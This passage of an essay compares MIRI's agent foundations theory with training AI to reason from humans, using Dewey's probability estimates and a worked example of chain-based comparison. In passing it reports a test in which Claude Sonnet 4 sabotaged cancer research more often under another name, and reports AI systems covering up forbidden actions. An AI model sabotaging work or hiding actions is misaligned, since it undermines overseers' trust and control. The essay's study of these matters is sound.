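The third problem is logical uncertainty. Someone who can't compute the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. Ideally, solutions to all four problems would combine into a full description of an agent that reasons well, ignoring efficiency. The closest existing model is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI is unsatisfying.

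As Dewey understood MIRI's argument, people may be unable to correct an AI system once it is capable enough, so even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will probably make many such mistakes.

The alternative, which Dewey called "learning to reason from humans", relies on training instead of formal theory. Developers usually train a system to produce good results and let its way of reasoning emerge. Here they would train the reasoning itself to match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Developers would also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

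Dewey took much of this from Paul Christiano, who argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes. Even a vague understanding is enough to know that people don't want to be killed. A system that is roughly right would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would help it correct its remaining errors.

### How the figures fit together

| Judgement | Dewey's figure |
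|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| A mature theory would significantly help researchers to build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75% |
| A mature theory would be very helpful, given reasonable amounts of other research | 10% |

Dewey put a question mark after the 25% and the 75%, and called the 10% the figure that mattered for the decision.

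The 20% chance that the theory helps already includes the risk that it doesn't apply, so multiplying it by the 25% chance that the theory applies would count that risk twice. If the theory can help only where it applies, the two figures imply an 80% chance that it helps if it applies (0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8).

The step from 20% to 10% accounts for the chance that other research leaves the theory with nothing to add. The 75% is Dewey's confidence that other research is more promising, and a less promising agenda can still be useful. Dewey thought that parts of the theory, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for the alternative. If the 75% were instead the chance that other research makes the theory unnecessary, independently of whether the theory works, the result would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, half of Dewey's figure. If the theory kept a third of its chance of helping when other research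 was more promising, the result would be 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 10%.

Dewey also chose 10% because he considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful, and thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

We can't conclude from these figures that the alternative is seven and a half times as likely to succeed, because the 75% isn't a chance of success and the 10% applies only if the theory reaches maturity. If researchers had a 30% chance of getting that far, the theory agenda would have about a 3% chance of being very helpful. Dewey gave no figure for the chance of reaching maturity in either agenda.

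### Which obstacles both agendas face

Dewey's main objection was that the theory might not fit the systems that developers build. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Neural networks might work so differently that a description in MIRI's terms would be correct but useless. Learning to reason from humans also has to fit real systems, but it resembled existing research so closely that Dewey would have been very surprised if it didn't fit. Both agendas depend on this step, though Dewey doubted it more for MIRI's, and he was right to include it in the comparison.

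Practicality is a more doubtful case. Dewey chose 25% partly because the theory's descriptions might be too demanding for any practical system. But restricting a system to reasoning that people approve of could also make it slower or weaker. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment research, asked how such a system would compete with one whose owner let it use any technique that worked. Another commenter thought the theory had the same problem. Dewey's review counts impracticality only against the theory. Correcting this would probably change little, because impracticality was one of several reasons for the low figure. If it had reduced the chance of fit by a fifth, removing it would raise the 25% to about 31%.

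Dewey saw one large obstacle to both agendas, which was that nobody knew how to make machine learning robust enough, or understand it well enough, to be highly confident in the result. He thought any method that relies on learning what people want would face the same obstacle. In the discussion he added that no approach he knew of, including MIRI's, would come close to mathematical certainty.

Dai complained more broadly that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had examined it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Suppose critics have found six problems in one agenda and three in a newer one, and researchers have an independent 80% chance of solving each problem. The chance of solving them all seems to be 51% for the newer agenda and 26% for the older one. If closer study would reveal three more problems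 in the newer agenda, its chance is also 26%.

Christiano accepted the basic point but replied that his approach was more concrete, which made it easier to criticise. He also argued that MIRI would eventually meet the same problems, and gave three examples:

- Formal theories of learning from evidence have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.
- Both agendas have to break thinking down into small steps.
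- Both need a definition of what people would want after careful reflection, and MIRI's had avoided detailed criticism partly by being vague.

Dai agreed that the agendas face similar difficulties over the definition but disputed the other two examples. If a formal theory of learning is unreliable, Dai argued, theorists can look for a better one instead of patching it. The agendas also break thinking down differently, since MIRI wants to design an agent that can safely improve itself, while Christiano wants to organise many copies of a human, each working for a short time.

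Even if both agendas require breaking thinking down, that step may be harder for one than for the other. Christiano claimed that a solution to agent foundations would also solve his version of the problem, but that the reverse was not true. If so, his version must be at least as likely to be solved as agent foundations. Dai did not see why the claim was true, and they did not settle the question in their exchange.

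Christiano concluded from the overlap that researchers should concentrate on the difficulties common to both approaches. Progress on those difficulties would help both approaches, even if it didn't change how they ranked.

### What counts as applying a theory

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted most of Dewey's summary but had a different idea of how the theory would help. He worried about early design choices that seem minor but later make an AI system very hard to align, and he didn't expect developers to prove a system safe or remove every bug. He compared these design choices to one made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

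Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined existing ideas. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose work gave engineers the right concepts. By that standard, a theory can be useful without fully describing any real system. Dewey had heard from two accomplished machine learning researchers that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker argument for funding than the one he understood MIRI to be making.

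Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later separated four arguments that people had been mixing up:

| Argument | What the research has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insight into AI safety |
| Deconfusion | A much clearer understanding of agents |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from scratch |
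| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave |

Soares's defence is closest to the case for deconfusion, while most of Dewey's objections concern an exact theory. Rice and Manheim treat precise specification and prediction as special cases of deconfusion, so neither can be more likely to succeed than deconfusion. But the clearer understanding that deconfusion provides may be less valuable than an exact theory.

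The argument also determines which later step is hardest. A theory that predicts how any agent behaves has to work for whatever neural networks developers build, and Dewey's 25% reflects that difficulty. Precise specification avoids this problem because developers would build the agent from the theory. But they would have to give up their existing methods, which makes adoption harder.

### Why Dewey still favoured some support

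Dewey's other evidence against the theory was that few AI researchers supported it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside universities had discouraged researchers, but the reviewers had described the papers accurately, and some had praised one of the papers. Other topics MIRI proposed had also attracted academic interest.

Dai noticed that all four technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods that used it. If they shared a blind spot, their four opinions were weaker evidence than they seemed. However, Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano, who had developed the rival approach, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. *What just happened?* criticises Dewey more harshly, for deferring to researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

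Despite the low figure, Dewey wanted someone to continue the work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if the work proved important. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas most technical safety work also needed staff time. But the theory was less useful for drawing AI researchers into safety work, which Dewey expected to be the main benefit of Open Philanthropy's grants at the time. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

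The value of an extra grant depends on what it changes. If a grant raises the chance of a mature theory by 2 percentage points, and a mature theory has a 10% chance of being very helpful, the grant adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of getting a very helpful theory. One commenter thought that a topic with a 10% chance of being decisive deserved as many people as were available, but that 10% doesn't measure how much an extra grant would add.

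Krakovna's portfolio argument, published a month after the review, is another reason to support MIRI, because MIRI's unusual assumptions make its work more likely to succeed where other agendas fail. But Dewey's 10% already allows for other research, so raising it further because MIRI's theory is different would partly double-count the same advantage.

Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some problems would probably show up in early AI systems, and researchers could then return to the theory. This plan works better if someone has kept working on the theory. Suppose the alternative has a 25% chance of failing and, if it fails, researchers have a 40% chance of realising in time that they need the theory. If support raises the theory's chance of being ready from 10% to 30%, it adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 2 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Support would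 add nothing if the first clear failure came from a system too powerful to stop, and Dewey was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not appear early.

### Steps that applied research leaves unstated

The case for learning to reason from humans sounds simple: if people approve of every step, the decision should be safe. Written as a chain, it needs more than that:

1. Training produces reasoning that people approve of in tests.
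2. The reasoning that people see is what actually produces the system's decisions.
3. People can tell when a step is harmful.
4. All this remains true when the system is more capable than the people judging it.
5. Developers adopt the method and keep using it under competition.

A successful experiment can establish the first link while assuming the second. The commenter who suspected that some alignment papers don't measure what their authors think gave an example from neuroscience. Two methods were used to time how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal, and one gave about 1 millisecond while the other gave about 10. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption about what one of the methods measured. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both numbers, so resolving the disagreement requires questioning what each method measures.

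Alignment researchers have since run into this problem. For example, Anthropic trained Claude directly on dilemmas, which improved its test scores but not its audit results. The second link has also become harder to check as newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Defenders of theory stress the fourth link most. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that most of the field works on topics beside the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. This criticism isn't fair to Dewey. One of his reasons for not going above 75% was that learned reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human, and he accepted that very little research had addressed this. He left the second link implicit and did not discuss whether the method could survive competition.

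Listing these steps should lower an overconfident estimate for applied work, but it does not make the theory more likely to succeed. The theory also has a version of the measurement problem, because a formal definition of alignment may fail to capture what people mean by it. One commenter complained that MIRI's work had no experimental feedback at all, but Dewey thought researchers could get some. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. Researchers could check whether the theory helps explain how such programs fail. Dewey thought successes of this kind were the most likely way for his 25% to rise.

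### What happened to the theory

Open Philanthropy soon increased its support for MIRI, recommending $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 and another $2.65 million over two years in 2019. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes one reason for the increase: an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical uncertainty. The review was good evidence of the quality of the mathematics, but weaker evidence about whether the theory would fit real AI systems.

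By then MIRI had moved much of its effort to a new, mostly unpublished programme to find foundations for AI other than today's machine learning. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it and produced new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

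In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. In a discussion of MIRI (2025)'s fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time", while a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

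Dewey's 10% estimate remains untested, because it was the chance that a mature theory would be very helpful, and the theory never matured. Even a direct test would provide little evidence. If an optimist had given a mature theory a 50% chance of being very helpful and it had then not been very helpful, that result would have been 1.8 times as likely on Dewey's estimate as on the optimist's (0.9 / 0.5).

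The history is more informative about the step Dewey left out, the chance of finishing in time. MIRI's leaders gave up mainly because the work was too slow for the time they thought remained. Both agendas can succeed only if dangerous AI arrives late enough, but they take different amounts of time. If one takes five years and the other twenty, the chance of finishing in time doesn't cancel out of the comparison.

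MIRI's spending rose from about $2 million a year to more than $7 million between 2016 and 2020, but the new programme was its largest focus in those years. The increase therefore doesn't show whether more money would have helped agent foundations.

Dewey's 25% is easier to update. Much of it came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. If he had given that possibility a 50% chance, and the theory a 40% chance of applying in that case and 10% otherwise, his overall estimate would have been 25%. Today's most capable systems use deep learning, so on those numbers his estimate would now be close to 10%. An early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on *What just happened?*, likewise saw little connection between the field and the AI systems companies are now developing.

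### What happened to the alternative

Applied alignment grew quickly inside the leading AI companies, but the method that spread, RLHF, mainly rewards answers that people like, whereas Dewey wanted to train the reasoning behind them. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team that year, after the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, which suggests that applied research can also lose out to competing priorities inside a company.

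Some researchers find the results since then reassuring. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, published by Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

These changes of mind support Dewey's expectation that learning from people would work well on early systems. They are weaker evidence for his 75%, because that figure also depends on systems more capable than the people judging them. Transformer also describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

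## A comparison worked through from start to finish

Dewey gave figures for only some of the steps, but a full comparison needs an estimate for each one. The example here compares two invented agendas, Theory and Training, which resemble the two chains set out at the start. All the probabilities are illustrative, so the results are not evidence about any real agenda. The procedure has seven steps:

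1. Fix one endpoint and one date for both agendas.
2. Write out both chains in equal detail.
3. Add any steps that supporters leave unstated, and any other routes to the endpoint.
4. Classify each link as agenda-specific, shared or unequal shared.
5. Estimate each link's probability given the links before it.
6. Drop only the shared links whose probabilities are equal.
7. Vary the estimates to see what changes the ranking.

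### Writing out both chains

Suppose the endpoint is that, by the end of 2040, the leading developers use a method from the agenda on AI systems more capable than the people who check them, and the method makes those systems much safer. A theorem that arrives in 2045 would then count as a failure. A different endpoint could decide the result in advance. Training would almost certainly win if the goal were better-behaved chatbots by 2028, and Theory might win if it were a clearer definition of an agent. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, likewise restricts its summary measures of value to options that meet the same objectives. A common endpoint also makes success about equally valuable for both agendas, so the comparison can leave that value out.

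A supporter of Training might describe it in two steps: the method works on current models, and it costs developers little. If each step has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance of success is 0.81. This description leaves out whether the method carries over to stronger models, whether developers detect the failures that remain, and whether they keep using the method under competition. Adding those three steps reduces the chance to 0.061. A supporter of Theory might stress that a correct theorem would hold however capable a system became, and say less about whether anyone will find one. The fault-tree experiments suggest that uneven detail biases readers, so each chain in the table has five steps.

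| Theory | Chance | Training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the result | 0.15 | The method works on current models | 0.9 |
| It applies to real systems | 0.3 | It carries over to stronger models | 0.25 |
| It works at high capability | 0.8 | Developers detect the remaining failures | 0.5 |
| Developers accept the cost | 0.5 | Developers accept the cost | 0.9 |
| They keep it under competition | 0.6 | They keep it under competition | 0.6 |
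| **Product** | **0.011** | **Product** | **0.061** |

The 0.8 is much higher than the agenda's roughly 1% chance of success because it assumes that researchers have already found the result and that it applies to real systems.

Training has separate links for current and stronger models because success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. Even a small change in the situation can affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research in a test, and it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

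### Deciding which links to drop

Dividing 0.0608 by 0.0108 gives 5.6, so Training is 5.6 times as likely to reach the endpoint. Both chains have five links, so the gap comes entirely from the probabilities.

Survival under competition has the same probability in both chains, so dropping it leaves the ratio at 5.6, with products of 0.018 for Theory and 0.101 for Training. Both agendas also need developers to accept the method's cost, but this shared link is unequal because developers would be less likely to accept the higher cost of Theory's method. Dropping this link as well changes the products to 0.036 and 0.113 and lowers the ratio to 3.1, which hides almost half of Training's lead.

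Another shared link with unequal probabilities is harder to spot because it has a different name in each chain. Both methods must work on highly capable systems, and the probability of this is 0.8 for Theory ("works at high capability") and 0.25 for Training ("carries over to stronger models"). Dropping this link from the original chains would raise the ratio to 18, which favours Training, whereas leaving out cost favours Theory.

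Even the link with equal values depends on a judgement. Developers have more reason to abandon a costly method, but those who adopt one may be more committed to safety. Using 0.6 for both agendas assumes that these effects balance. If Theory's figure were 0.5, the link would not cancel out and the ratio would be 6.75.

### Adding other routes

Theory could also reach the endpoint if its ideas improved an applied method. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that they lead to a method that works on highly capable systems, and a 0.9 chance that developers then accept its cost, since it would fit their existing way of building models. This ideas route has a probability of 0.045 before the last link, compared with 0.018 for the direct route. If the two are independent up to that point, and survival under competition is a single event common to both, Theory's chance of success is

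[1 − (1 − 0.018) × (1 − 0.045)] × 0.6 = 0.037

That is more than three times the original figure, and it reduces Training's lead from 5.6 to 1.6.

The 0.05 must be the chance that the ideas make an applied method succeed when it would otherwise have failed. If the analyst also counts cases where the method would have worked without them, they credit Theory with Training's success.

The routes may not be independent, because both could rely on the same account of agents. In the worst case for Theory, the direct route succeeds only when the ideas route does, so it adds nothing to Theory's chance. That chance is then 0.045 × 0.6 = 0.027, and the ratio is 2.25. The ratio therefore depends less on whether the routes are independent than on whether the ideas route exists.

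An analyst should look just as hard for other routes for Training. Suppose that when the method doesn't carry over, there is a 0.1 chance that developers notice and repair it in time. The chance of getting past carry-over and detection then rises from 0.125 to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Training's total becomes 0.097, and the ratio of its total to Theory's rises from 1.6 to 2.6. The tests below leave out this repair route to keep the arithmetic short, so they start from the ratio of 1.6.

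### Halving and doubling the uncertain links

The table shows the effect of changing each of the five least certain estimates while keeping the others the same. A ratio below 1 means Theory is ahead. The last column gives the estimate at which the two agendas would be equally likely to succeed. *The Green Book 2026* calls this a switching value and recommends asking what value would make the preferred option less attractive than another.

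| Link | Estimate | Ratio if halved | Ratio if doubled | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: researchers find the result | 0.15 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| Theory: it applies to real systems | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.98 |
| Theory: its ideas rescue an applied method | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.094 |
| Training: it carries over to stronger models | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| Training: developers detect the remaining failures | 0.5 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 0.31 |

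Theory would rank ahead of Training if we halved the probability of either of Training's links, or doubled the chance that Theory's ideas rescue an applied method. Changing the probability that Theory fits real systems would reverse the ranking on its own only if that fit became almost certain, even though critics of theory often attack this link.

Changing one estimate at a time is only a first test, because it misses joint effects even in something as simple as price times quantity. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing investments that managers can later change, and found that the field relies far too much on this method. In the example here, doubling either the chance that researchers find the result or the chance that it applies to real systems leaves Training ahead, but doubling both reduces the ratio to 0.89 and puts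 Theory ahead.

Ten of the example's estimates affect the ranking. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) used the geometry of a ten-dimensional cube to calculate that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves over 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. They consider the method adequate only for models known to be linear.

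A broader test is to let each of the five uncertain links be halved, unchanged or doubled in every combination, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cases. Training is ahead in 155 of them and Theory in 88. Sorting the cases by one link at a time shows which links matter most:

| Link | Training ahead if halved | Training ahead if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Training: carries over, or failures detected (same result for each) | 27 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
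| Theory: its ideas rescue an applied method | 66 of 81 | 36 of 81 |
| Theory: result found, or applies to real systems (same result for each) | 59 of 81 | 44 of 81 |

These counts treat all the cases as equally plausible, and doubling the detection link makes detection certain, which favors Training. Even so, Theory is ahead in more than a third of the cases, which can't be seen from the single ratio of 1.6.

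Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how much uncertainty single estimates can hide. Their example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars is practically certain to contain intelligent life. If each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the average chance per star is still one in a billion, but there is about a 21% chance that the galaxy contains no intelligent life. Similarly, using ranges for independent links would not change an agenda's average chance of success, but it would show how easily the ranking could be wrong.

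### Checking against direct estimates

The analyst should also estimate each agenda's overall chance directly, preferably before seeing the products. Suppose the direct estimates are 4% for Theory and 25% for Training. The Theory estimate is close to its product of 3.7%, but the Training estimate is about four times its product of 6.1%. If the other links are unchanged, a 25% chance requires carry-over and detection to have a combined probability of 0.51 instead of 0.125, or about 0.72 each. If the analyst doesn't believe those probabilities, they probably overlooked one of the two links when making the direct estimate.

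The product can be less accurate than a direct estimate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Splitting helped with five of six very large quantities. Direct estimates of the yearly number of US car accidents were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from parts. But splitting made the answers worse for three of four smaller quantities. For the number of Argentines who move to the US each year, the average error rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47. People disagreed as much about each part of that problem as about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate.

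The same could be true of Training, because the chance that a method carries over to stronger models may be as hard to judge as the agenda's overall chance. The experiment also used mostly counts rather than probabilities, so it can't show which estimate to trust here.

MacGregor and Armstrong warn that errors in the same direction compound. Two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If all five links in a chain are 20% too low, the product is only a third of what it should be. When both chains have this bias, their products are too low by the same factor and the ratio between them is still 5.6, which is one reason to trust a comparison more than the separate totals. When a person's two estimates differ, they tend to settle on a figure in between, according to earlier work that MacGregor and Armstrong cite. Averaging 25% and 6.1% would give a figure for Training but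 wouldn't show which link caused the gap.

### Looking for a common cause

Carry-over and detection are the links most likely to change together, because more capable AI could weaken both. Stronger models may behave in ways that training did not cover, and they may be harder to monitor because they write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

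Suppose slow and fast growth in capability are equally likely. Carry-over and detection have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 if growth is slow, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it is fast. These average to 0.25 and 0.5, the figures in the original table. If a method carries over, growth is probably slow, so the chance of detection given carry-over is 0.68. If the analyst's 0.5 was an average over both scenarios, it was not conditional on the earlier link, and Training's total should be 0.083 instead of 0.061. That raises the ratio to 2.2.

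The ranking of the agendas also depends on the scenario. With slow growth, Training has a 0.156 chance of success and Theory still has 0.037. With fast growth, Training's chance falls to 0.010. Theorists would then have less time, but even if this halved both the chance of finding the result and the chance of rescuing an applied method, Theory would still have a 0.019 chance. On these numbers, someone confident that capability will grow quickly should therefore favour Theory, although Training is ahead on average.

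### Where extra money would do more

A funder also needs to know how much a grant would change each agenda's chance of success. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt models the chance that one extra dollar solves a research problem as k/z, where z is the total spent so far and k measures how tractable the problem is. If a solution is worth B, the expected benefit of that dollar is kB/z. The model assumes that each doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring the solution. If there is a probability p of success by the time spending reaches y, then

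k = p / ln(y/z)

Suppose Training has already received 25 times as much money as Theory, and total spending on each will grow tenfold by 2040. If we use their chances of success, 0.061 for Training and 0.037 for Theory, as p, then k is 1.6 times as large for Training. But z, the money already received, is 25 times as large for Training, so an extra dollar would raise Theory's chance of success by about 15 times as much as Training's. The grant should therefore go to Theory.

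This result depends on money producing progress at the same rate in both fields. If only a few people can do the mathematics and they already have funding, an extra dollar for Theory may achieve almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt also stresses that without the extra work, a solution usually arrives later rather than never. Under the endpoint used here, a grant makes a difference only if it moves success from after 2040 to before 2040.

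### The disagreement that decides the ranking

This comparison can show which disagreement decides the ranking, but not either agenda's real chance of success, because the inputs are guesses. Suppose two researchers disagree only about the chance that Training's method carries over to stronger models. If one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, they will rank the agendas in opposite orders, because the switching value is 0.15. If they disagreed only about the chance that Theory applies to real systems, with estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, both would still put Training ahead.

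A different link may decide the comparison for someone with other estimates. A researcher who sees no chance that Theory's ideas will rescue an applied method starts from a ratio of 5.6. The chance of carry-over would then have to fall below 0.044 before Theory came out ahead, so in a discussion with a defender of theory, it matters more to settle how likely such a rescue is. Past cases where theoretical ideas made an applied method work would be relevant evidence. Two researchers who disagree about carry-over would learn more by applying one training method unchanged to a series of increasingly capable models and measuring how much of the improvement remains in situations the training did not cover.
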